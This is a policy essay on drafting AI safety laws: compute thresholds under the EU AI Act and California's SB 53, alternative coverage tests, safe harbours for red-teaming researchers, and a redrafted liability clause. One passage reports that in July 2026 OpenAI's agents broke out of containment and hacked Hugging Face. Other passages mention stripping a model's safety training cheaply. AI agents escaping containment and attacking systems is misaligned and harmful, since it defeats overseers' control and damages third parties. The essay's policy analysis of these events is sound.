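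A Commission spokesperson described the test as fairly straightforward, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The same article reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be. Outsiders were therefore unsure about more than a third of those models, though the companies that trained them presumably could classify them.

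### One-third of the original training

The guidelines' line for fine-tuners is one-third of the computing that trained the original model. Suppose the letter-writing developer starts with a model that has 70 billion parameters and whose makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

One-third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. She has collected 100 million tokens, or about 200,000 letters of 500 tokens each, and training on them once takes

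6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is 1/50,000 of the threshold, and it would take about 24 hours on one H100 and cost roughly $50 at the assumed price. She can skip the formula and compare 100 million tokens with one-third of 15 trillion, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations.

Some companies do not disclose how much data they used. If a fine-tuner can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. The threshold becomes one-third of 10²⁵ for a base model with systemic risk, and one-third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for any other general-purpose model. In the example, the threshold falls to about one sixty-third of its previous level, but it is still almost 800 times the compute the developer used.

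A university group that trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of Icelandic text would use 4.2 × 10²² operations. That is 2% of the threshold that applies if the group knows how much computation the original model's training took, but it exceeds the lower threshold that applies if the group doesn't know. The group could therefore become a provider because another company kept that figure secret, and it might not know how much effort it must make to estimate the figure before the lower threshold applies. Its new duties would at least be limited to the modification, so it would have to document its own training data but not the original company's.

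The one-third figure is also a proxy for a vaguer test. The European Commission considers a fine-tuner to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", and it expects large amounts of training to have that effect. Small amounts of training sometimes do too, since researchers have removed a model's safety training for less than $200. The Commission's *General FAQ*, however, says that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one-third. This difference between the test and the FAQ gives a little reason to worry to someone who removes the safeguards from a very powerful model, but not to someone who fine-tunes a model to write plainer letters.

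### What to include in the count

A company near a threshold has more to worry about, because the total depends on which operations it includes. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines include only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, but a provider checking whether its model has systemic risk must include nearly all the operations that improved it. The guidelines also accept an estimate accurate to within 30%, so a model with an estimated total of 9 × 10²⁴ operations might really have taken 1.17 × 10²⁵ and be over the systemic-risk threshold.

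Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model, can add a lot to the systemic-risk count. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the count includes generating all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. The company generates ten tokens for each one it keeps, so if the models are the same size, generation adds 20 operations per parameter to the 6 for training, which more than quadruples the total. But the count excludes the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Read literally, this exclusion lets a company lower its total by publishing the data.

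For a distilled model, the guidelines exclude the computing used to train the larger model it imitates. This makes the smaller model's total easier to predict, because its developer may not know how much computing the larger one used. But a distilled model can also gain much of a frontier model's ability while staying well below the threshold.

The guidelines do not explicitly address the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, in which it tries a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to the better answers. They exclude the training of a separate model to grade the answers. The attempts resemble private synthetic data, so a cautious company would include them when it checks for systemic risk. It is less clear whether they "directly" contribute to parameter updates, which is the test for other models. California's law lists reinforcement learning among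 the kinds of training that count toward its threshold, but doesn't specify which operations are part of reinforcement learning.

Merging is the only one of these techniques that could create real doubt for a hobbyist. People merge models by averaging their weights, which can take minutes on a home computer and involves no new training. The systemic-risk count must include the training behind every merged model. Two separately trained models of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations each would add up to 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

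The person who merges them should not count as the provider, since she has used almost no computing herself. But someone could argue that "the training compute used for the modification" literally includes the compute used to train the second model, which would put her far above the one-third threshold. The European Commission gives no example that rules this out. It also doesn't explain how to count compute for the most common kind of merge, which combines two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The base model's training could be counted once or twice.

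The guidelines also leave unclear whether a company that fine-tunes a model must count earlier fine-tuning by others. Suppose one company adds 20% of the original computing, and a second company takes the result and adds another 20%. Together they have passed the one-third threshold, but neither has alone. The letter-writing developer can ignore this problem, because she would have to repeat her fine-tuning 50,000 times to reach the threshold by herself.

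### Strong models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported on December 4 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company did not stay below 10²⁶ by leaving later stages of training out of the count. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's very strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models.

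If some of Anthropic's models fell below the threshold, the company would still be a frontier developer under California's law, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the law's duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it. A company that trained only models below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable its models were.

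Better training methods explain much of the change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching the same ability takes one-sixth of the computing a year later. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. Because the number in the statute has stayed the same, it now corresponds to a higher level of ability.

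Hobbyists may not be catching up at the same speed, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. The models that fall below California's threshold come mostly from companies that can afford tens of millions of dollars of computing, which leaves a wide gap between them and someone who spends $50.

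Anthropic has proposed using some of that room. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. The proposal would leave independent developers no more likely to be covered than they are now. Without the restriction to large developers, it could cover a start-up or a well-funded university project that spent about $11 million.

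McCandlish also blames the 10²⁶ line for a gap that appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. He says the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on that line alone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That could refer to the kind of harm an incident must cause before a company has to report it, in which case a lower compute threshold would have made no difference. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law the month after the hack. The hack is good evidence that the law has a gap, but it is weaker evidence than the reports on Claude's training that the compute threshold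 is too high.

### Other ways to draw the line

Legislators have several alternatives to counting operations, and some laws already combine them.

| Test | Can an independent developer predict the result? | How well does it pick out dangerous models? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of operations | Yes, unless she is close to the line | Less well each year |
| Capabilities | Seldom without expensive testing | Potentially best, if the tests are good |
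| Revenue | Yes, from her own accounts | Poorly, because a new company can train a strong model before it earns much |
| Spending on AI | Yes | Better than revenue, but it misses cheap models |
| List of named models or companies | Yes, by looking it up | As well as the regulator's information allows, and often late |
| Number that a regulator can change | Yes for now, but less surely for next year | Better than a fixed number, if the changes come in time |

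Legislators care most about what a model can do, but a developer can't fully measure its capabilities until she has trained it, and the result depends on the questions and tools she uses. The EU AI Act has a capability test as well as its 10²⁵ compute threshold. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission expects that level to change over time. The duties start as soon as a model reaches it. A small laboratory that found a way to match the leading models with much less compute could therefore acquire serious duties without crossing any numerical threshold, and might not realize it.

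The threshold mainly creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A company can therefore rely on the threshold more to show that it is covered than to show that it is exempt.

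Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is a possible substitute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that AI companies use it when setting common limits on their models. It is a single number and tracks a model's ability more closely than the amount of computing does. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Companies also rarely publish it, so an independent developer would have trouble learning where her model stood.

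A revenue test is the easiest for volunteers to apply, since they know what they earn and don't need to understand the technology. But a developer's income is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Suppose investors give a new company $200 million, and it spends most of this on training a frontier model before it has any customers. California's law would require the company to publish a report on the model but not a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A spending test would cover this company, but such a test would become less accurate over time for the same reason that a compute threshold does.

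A list of named models would remove nearly all doubt for developers whose models are not on it. The EU has a version of this, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. This protects developers from being caught by surprise, but the Commission has to know about a model before designating it, and by then thousands of people may have copied the model if its weights are open.

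The Commission can also adjust the 10²⁵ figure and add other indicators as technology changes. Frequent adjustments would keep the threshold closer to the models that matter, but a developer planning a two-year project would be less sure where it would be when she finished. This uncertainty matters more for projects closer to the threshold. A start-up planning to use 5 × 10²⁴ operations could be over it within a year. Even if the Commission cut the figure to one-sixth every year, it would take almost seven years to fall to the size of the letter-writing developer's fine-tuning run.

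*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Lowering the compute threshold and adding a size test, as Anthropic suggests, would cover more of the strongest models without making the law harder for volunteers to understand.

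## How can an AI safety law be drafted so that people can tell whether it applies?

A developer can use a numerical threshold to check whether her project is big enough for an AI law to cover, but not to find out whether hosting or testing someone else's model counts as developing it, how much care is enough, or what happens if she misreads the law. Legislators have other techniques for these questions and have tried most of them in earlier technology laws.

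### Exemptions and knowledge requirements

An exemption based on a licence, like the one in California's AB 1856, lets a developer check whether the law applies to her by reading the licence she chose. It is hard to apply when a product mixes licences, and it may exempt a company of any size that publishes something under a qualifying licence.

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts non-commercial activity, which protects people who earn nothing from their software. Most of the doubt about whether the exemption applies arises when developers accept donations or sell support, and a developer can go from having no duties to having all of them when she releases her first paid edition. Legislators could instead exempt anyone whose software earns less than a fixed sum, such as €10,000 a year. Income is easier to check than whether an activity is "commercial", although this rule would also exempt small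 sellers of insecure products.

An exemption can depend on the product. US export rules, for example, exempt published encryption source code whether it comes from a volunteer or a large company. This approach stops working when somebody combines the exempt product with something else, as Valve does in SteamOS. An exemption can also depend on a person's role, as it does for contributors and stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act, but people can change roles without noticing.

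An exemption is more predictable if a developer has to meet only one of its conditions rather than all of them. Suppose a law exempts models that are openly licensed, non-commercial and small, and a developer is 90% sure that hers meets each condition. If these doubts are independent, she can be only 73% sure of meeting all three, but 99.9% sure of meeting at least one. However, requiring only one condition would also exempt a frontier company that publishes its weights. Legislators can avoid this by exempting all small models and setting stricter conditions for exempting larger ones.

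A knowledge requirement limits liability to people who knew certain facts. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or supply software designed to generate child sexual abuse images, though the offence is not yet in force. A person charged with supplying such software has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no "cause to suspect". Someone who runs a site that stores other people's files is exempt until they know that a file is illegal, and must then promptly remove it.

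These provisions protect a site that hosts thousands of models it has never examined. But a host that receives a complaint about a harmless model must decide whether it now "knows" something, and deleting the model is the safest response. Requiring that a person knew the law, as the Blanche memorandum does, also gives more protection to people who never read the law. Legislators can avoid that by making liability depend on what the developer knew about her model or what she meant it to do. Texas's AI act, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime. A developer can tell whether this ban applies to her because she knows her own aims, but a careless developer may escape liability.

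### Notices, warnings and public enforcement

A notice that is easy to send, like the encryption email, lets developers who are unsure whether the law applies send it and carry on. It stops being easy if officials add questions that need a lawyer, and developers who want to stay anonymous may refuse to send even an easy one.

Texas also gives people 60 days to correct a violation after the state's Attorney General warns them. A developer who honestly misreads the law can then fix her mistake instead of paying a fine. But a company can also ignore the law until the warning arrives, and a warning comes too late if the violation was publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

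Some laws let only a public authority sue. This would have helped in the disputes over section 1201, where much of the harm came from private companies' letters. But companies may still withhold products under such a law. In 2018 Google blocked users in Illinois and Texas from an app feature that matched selfies with museum portraits. Both states had laws on biometric data, but Illinois allowed private lawsuits, while Texas left enforcement to its Attorney General. Public enforcement also depends on an official with the staff and the will to act.

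### Advance rulings, sandboxes and worked examples

With an advance ruling, applicants learn how the law applies to their project before they start. Officials answered Peter Junger's questions about his encryption programs in about three weeks, but took years to correct their mistaken answer to Daniel Bernstein. A ruling also has to bind everyone who could bring a case against the applicant. Otherwise developers could still be charged, as the makers of Samourai Wallet were even though FinCEN's staff read the law differently from prosecutors.

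Fees can keep small applicants away. In 2023 the US Internal Revenue Service charged about $38,000 for a typical ruling on tax law, though people with incomes under $250,000 paid about $3,000. Most hobby projects could not justify even the lower fee.

A no-action letter is weaker than a ruling because an agency's staff say only that they do not plan to recommend enforcement. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began offering such letters in 2016 and had issued one by the end of 2018. The SEC issued its first for a digital token in April 2019, to a company that wanted to sell tokens for prepaid jet flights. Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that the tokens were so clearly not securities that the letter might make securities law seem broader. Other developers who see a company ask permission for something obviously lawful may conclude that they need permission too.

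A regulatory sandbox lets a business try out a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority received 146 applications for the first two rounds of its sandbox and accepted 50. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than comparable firms outside it. This is good evidence that sandboxes help start-ups, but it matters less for volunteer developers, who are not looking for investors. The EU AI Act makes its sandboxes free for small businesses in most cases and rules out fines for participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith, but a hobbyist would still have to write an application, which might take longer than the project itself.

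Worked examples help many people work out for free whether a law applies to them. The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act uses them, but it does not bind courts. Legislators can put examples in the statute itself, as in the Indian Penal Code of 1860, which included short illustrations in many of its sections. Examples can mislead people whose projects resemble none of them, and they become outdated as technology changes.

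A law can deal with outdated provisions by setting dates for reviewing them. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Under section 1201's three-year cycle, researchers' protection expires while the ban remains in force. An AI safety law can avoid this problem by making its exemptions permanent and applying any stricter threshold only to training that starts after a notice period.

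### Safe harbours for people who test AI

Researchers who test a chatbot for dangerous behavior often have to break its terms of service, which forbid many of the prompts that would reveal a problem. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises, one of which is a legal safe harbour. A company that offered it would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The company would drop claims under section 1201, treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, and waive conflicting terms of service.

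Under a technical safe harbour, an AI company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts and would let researchers appeal suspensions. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They acknowledge that their evidence leaves out people who were too worried to start such research.

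Some companies had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still not know whether she was protected. The proposal would let a court decide, which is fairer, though "good faith" would still be a standard that has to be judged case by case. After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its policy to "academic model safety research", a phrase that may leave amateurs unsure whether their work qualifies.

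A company's promise not to take legal action over research cannot bind prosecutors or other companies. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard text for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organizations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. The text covers only systems the organization owns or controls.

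Researchers benefit only if companies adopt the text. HackerOne describes its older safe harbour for security research, introduced in 2022, as "widely adopted". *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the small security project pwnkit, found it in 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes pwnkit's account could see. Outsiders can't check the figure because pwnkit keeps its data private.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the most detailed commitment so far. Companies whose models pose systemic risk promise to give outside evaluators free access and not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" over their tests or findings. The ban on technical retaliation should cover account suspensions. Evaluators must meet five conditions, including not deliberately disrupting the model and not misusing other people's data. A list of conditions like this is easier to check than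 a requirement of "good faith". The company cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

But the companies write the criteria for choosing evaluators, so someone who tests a model without applying first may not qualify. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also describes the code as voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused.

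Only a government can protect researchers whose tests might themselves be crimes. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explained that UK law blocked companies from checking whether AI models could produce child sexual abuse images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did. Since June 29, 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has let a minister create a defence for testers whom the government authorizes. The minister may set conditions and charge fees. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI developers and child protection organizations as likely testers. Authorized testers will know what testing they may legally do, but everyone else will still face the legal risk, which is easier to justify for this material than for most AI research.

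The United States has no comparable statute for AI evaluators. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the 2024 proposal, urges policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority. The Federation of American Scientists has also published its own proposal.

### Evasion, false openness and new hazards

Companies arrange their affairs around precise legal thresholds. Many duties in French labour law begin at 50 employees, and the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found unusually many firms just below that size. An AI company could similarly stop training just below a threshold or split the work between subsidiaries. Legislators can counter this by applying the threshold to the combined spending of related companies over several years. They can also ban arrangements made mainly to avoid the threshold, but only for developers who have passed half of it,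 so that hobbyists never need to interpret the ban.

Companies can evade vague laws too, because good lawyers can argue that whatever a company did was reasonable. When a company evades a precise law, it is at least easier to see what it did.

Exemptions for open source also give companies a reason to exaggerate how open they are. Meta has called its Llama models open source, although their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The Commission's 2025 guidelines address this by listing what a licence must allow and rejecting licences that permit only non-commercial use or limit the number of users. This also excludes hobbyists who choose a non-commercial licence to stop companies from profiting from their work. They need a separate exemption, such as one for small projects.

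The objection that hazards change faster than statutes is harder to answer. A regulator can lower a spending threshold as training gets cheaper, but no workable threshold will cover someone who removes a model's safeguards at almost no cost. To cover that person, a law has to regulate what people do with models, and it would then apply to everyone, however little they spend.

### Choi's case for liability

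Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, rejects the assumption that people who give software away should be exempt from liability. He cites audits that found open-source code in up to 96% of commercial and government software, and a report that only 11% of open-source projects are actively maintained. One of his examples is XZ Utils, a compression tool maintained by a single unpaid volunteer and installed on hundreds of millions of computers. Between 2021 and 2024, an attacker using a false identity won the volunteer's trust, took over much of the work and inserted a backdoor. An engineer happened to find it before it spread widely.

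Choi compares donated code to donated food and blood. American courts do not ordinarily excuse negligence because the person was being charitable. Legislatures have given food donors extra protection, but they can still be liable for gross negligence. Choi would hold people who donate code liable under a standard of either gross negligence or professional negligence, which judges them by the customs of their profession. Large hosting sites would have separate duties, such as verifying identities and scanning for known flaws. Researchers would have a safe harbour for code they share for academic purposes, perhaps on separate sites. He writes that the same principles extend to open-weight AI models.

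He hopes that liability will improve software partly by "discouraging casual amateurism", so the loss of some projects is intended, and better wording would not prevent it. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how many good projects would also disappear, which he does not estimate.

Gross negligence is a much more predictable standard than professional negligence. Professional negligence requires a profession with agreed customs, but Choi himself says that software developers lack consensus about good practice. Gross negligence only requires people to avoid obviously terrible conduct. Like the lowered standard in the earlier example about security precautions, it can lead cautious people to take about the right amount of care. A legislature could make the standard clearer by listing the worst practices, such as concealing a serious flaw that someone has reported.

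It is doubtful that liability would have helped in the XZ Utils case. The attacker's accomplices pressed the volunteer who ran the project to share control because he was slow to maintain it, and fear of a lawsuit might have made him give in sooner. Identity checks by hosting sites would have made the deception harder, though a well-funded group could forge documents. Such checks would also exclude honest volunteers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

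### Redrafting a vague clause

Suppose a bill says: "Developers of advanced AI who fail to take reasonable care are liable to a penalty of up to $1 million." Five cases show what is wrong with it:

- The hobbyist is the developer who spent $50 fine-tuning a model to simplify official letters.
- The university laboratory trained a large model on Icelandic text, using computing worth about $47,000.
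- The start-up has no customers yet and has spent $15 million on training a general-purpose model of its own.
- The hosting site distributes a million models made by other people and has spent $12 million on training its own.
- The frontier company spends billions of dollars a year.

Only the frontier company can be sure that the original clause covers it, and even it does not know how much care is reasonable.

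The first change is to define a developer as "a person who, together with its affiliates, has used computing worth more than $10 million at market rental prices to train general-purpose AI models in the past 24 months". Computing that other people used to train a base model does not count. The hobbyist and the laboratory are far below this threshold, but a larger academic project might have to check whether it meets the definition. For example, the Swiss universities behind Apertus trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which would cost about $7 million at the prices used earlier.

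The second change replaces "reasonable care" with specific duties. Before releasing a model, a developer must run the tests on the regulator's published list, report the results, and fix any failure. It also must not release a model that it knows would substantially help with a biological attack or a major cyberattack. Companies that spend over $1 billion must also still take reasonable care, because they can afford legal advice and a fixed list of tests will miss some of the dangers that only they can discover.

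Defining the harm by numbers gives developers much less certainty than a spending threshold does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, that company's draft applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. A developer would have to predict the deaths to know whether the law applies, whereas a court could count them after a disaster.

The third change concerns hosting and dangerous fine-tuning. A site that only stores or distributes a model is not its developer, but must remove the model if the regulator identifies the file and orders its removal. The site doesn't have to judge complaints, though a dangerous model may stay online while the regulator decides. The clause also bans training a model for the purpose of helping someone carry out an attack. The hobbyist knows that this is not her purpose, but the laboratory might be less sure about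 its own if it removed a model's safeguards to study the danger. The ban therefore needs an exception for research in which nobody outside the group receives the weights.

| Version | Hobbyist | University laboratory | Start-up | Hosting site | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unclear | Unclear | Probably covered, duty unclear | Unclear | Covered, duty unclear |
| Defines "developer" | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, duty unclear | Covered, but perhaps for users' models too | Covered, duty unclear |
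| Lists duties | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, duty mostly clear | Covered, but perhaps for users' models too | Covered, duty partly clear |
| Adds hosting rule and ban | Only the ban applies | Only the ban applies, with a research exception | Covered, duty mostly clear | Covered for its own models, and must obey removal orders | Covered, duty partly clear |

The last change reduces the consequences of mistakes. Only the regulator can sue, and it must first give 60 days' warning unless the developer broke the ban or published dangerous weights. Anyone can ask for a free ruling that binds both the regulator and prosecutors. The statute includes the five cases as examples. The regulator may lower the $10 million threshold once a year with six months' notice, but never below $1 million, so an official cannot gradually extend the law to hobbyists.

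The final version is several times as long as the original, and its testing duties don't apply to a start-up that builds a very capable model for $9 million. But a hobbyist needs to read only the definition and the ban.

### Testing a draft on developers

Drafters are poor judges of their own clarity because they already know what they meant. They could test a bill by giving independent developers the text and descriptions of perhaps 20 projects, then asking which projects it covers. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia used a similar method for *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), asking members of the public, law students and judges whether things such as bicycles and airplanes were vehicles.

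Each drafter would first write down whether the bill applies to each test case. If their answers differ, the bill is not ready to show anyone else. Opponents of the bill should supply some of the cases, since the drafters may choose easy ones.

Suppose ten developers classify the five cases above. These invented results show how to score them:

| Case | Drafters' answer | Developers who say "covered" under the original | Developers who say "covered" under the final version |
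|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's letter-writing model | No | 4 | 1 |
| Laboratory's Icelandic model | No | 5 | 1 |
| Start-up's own model | Yes | 8 | 9 |
| Hosting site, for a user's model | No | 5 | 1 |
| Frontier company's model | Yes | 10 | 10 |

Two developers picked at random agree about a case 60% of the time under the original clause. That sounds respectable, but people who guess will also agree quite often. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

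κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement, Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, and a κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Under the original version, developers answered "covered" 64% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 0.54, and κ is 0.13. Under the final version, P rises to 0.84, Pₑ is about 0.51, and κ is 0.68.

Developers can also agree with each other and all be wrong, so the test should compare their answers with the drafters'. For the three cases the drafters meant to leave out, developers wrongly answered "covered" 14 times out of 30 under the original version and 3 times under the final one. These errors show how often developers think the law reaches further than the drafters intended. For the two cases the drafters meant to cover, wrong answers fell from 2 out of 20 to 1. Legislators should check both kinds of error, because a redraft could reassure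 hobbyists but confuse the companies the law is supposed to regulate.

A real test needs more people. With 60 developers, a measured error rate of 10% on one case would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. Organizers should recruit beyond the mailing lists of campaign groups. They could also pay a small bonus for each answer that matches the drafters', so that people who want a wider exemption have less reason to exaggerate the bill's reach. Half the participants could read a news summary instead of the bill, since many developers will never see the statute.

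The drafters' answers are only predictions of what courts will decide, so a panel of lawyers who did not work on the bill should also classify the cases. The test also doesn't measure how developers will act, since a developer who correctly concludes that a law does not cover her may still abandon her project.

Congress has a chance to try this. On November 19, 2026, three House members published an outline of a bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Definitions are easy to change while a bill is still an outline.
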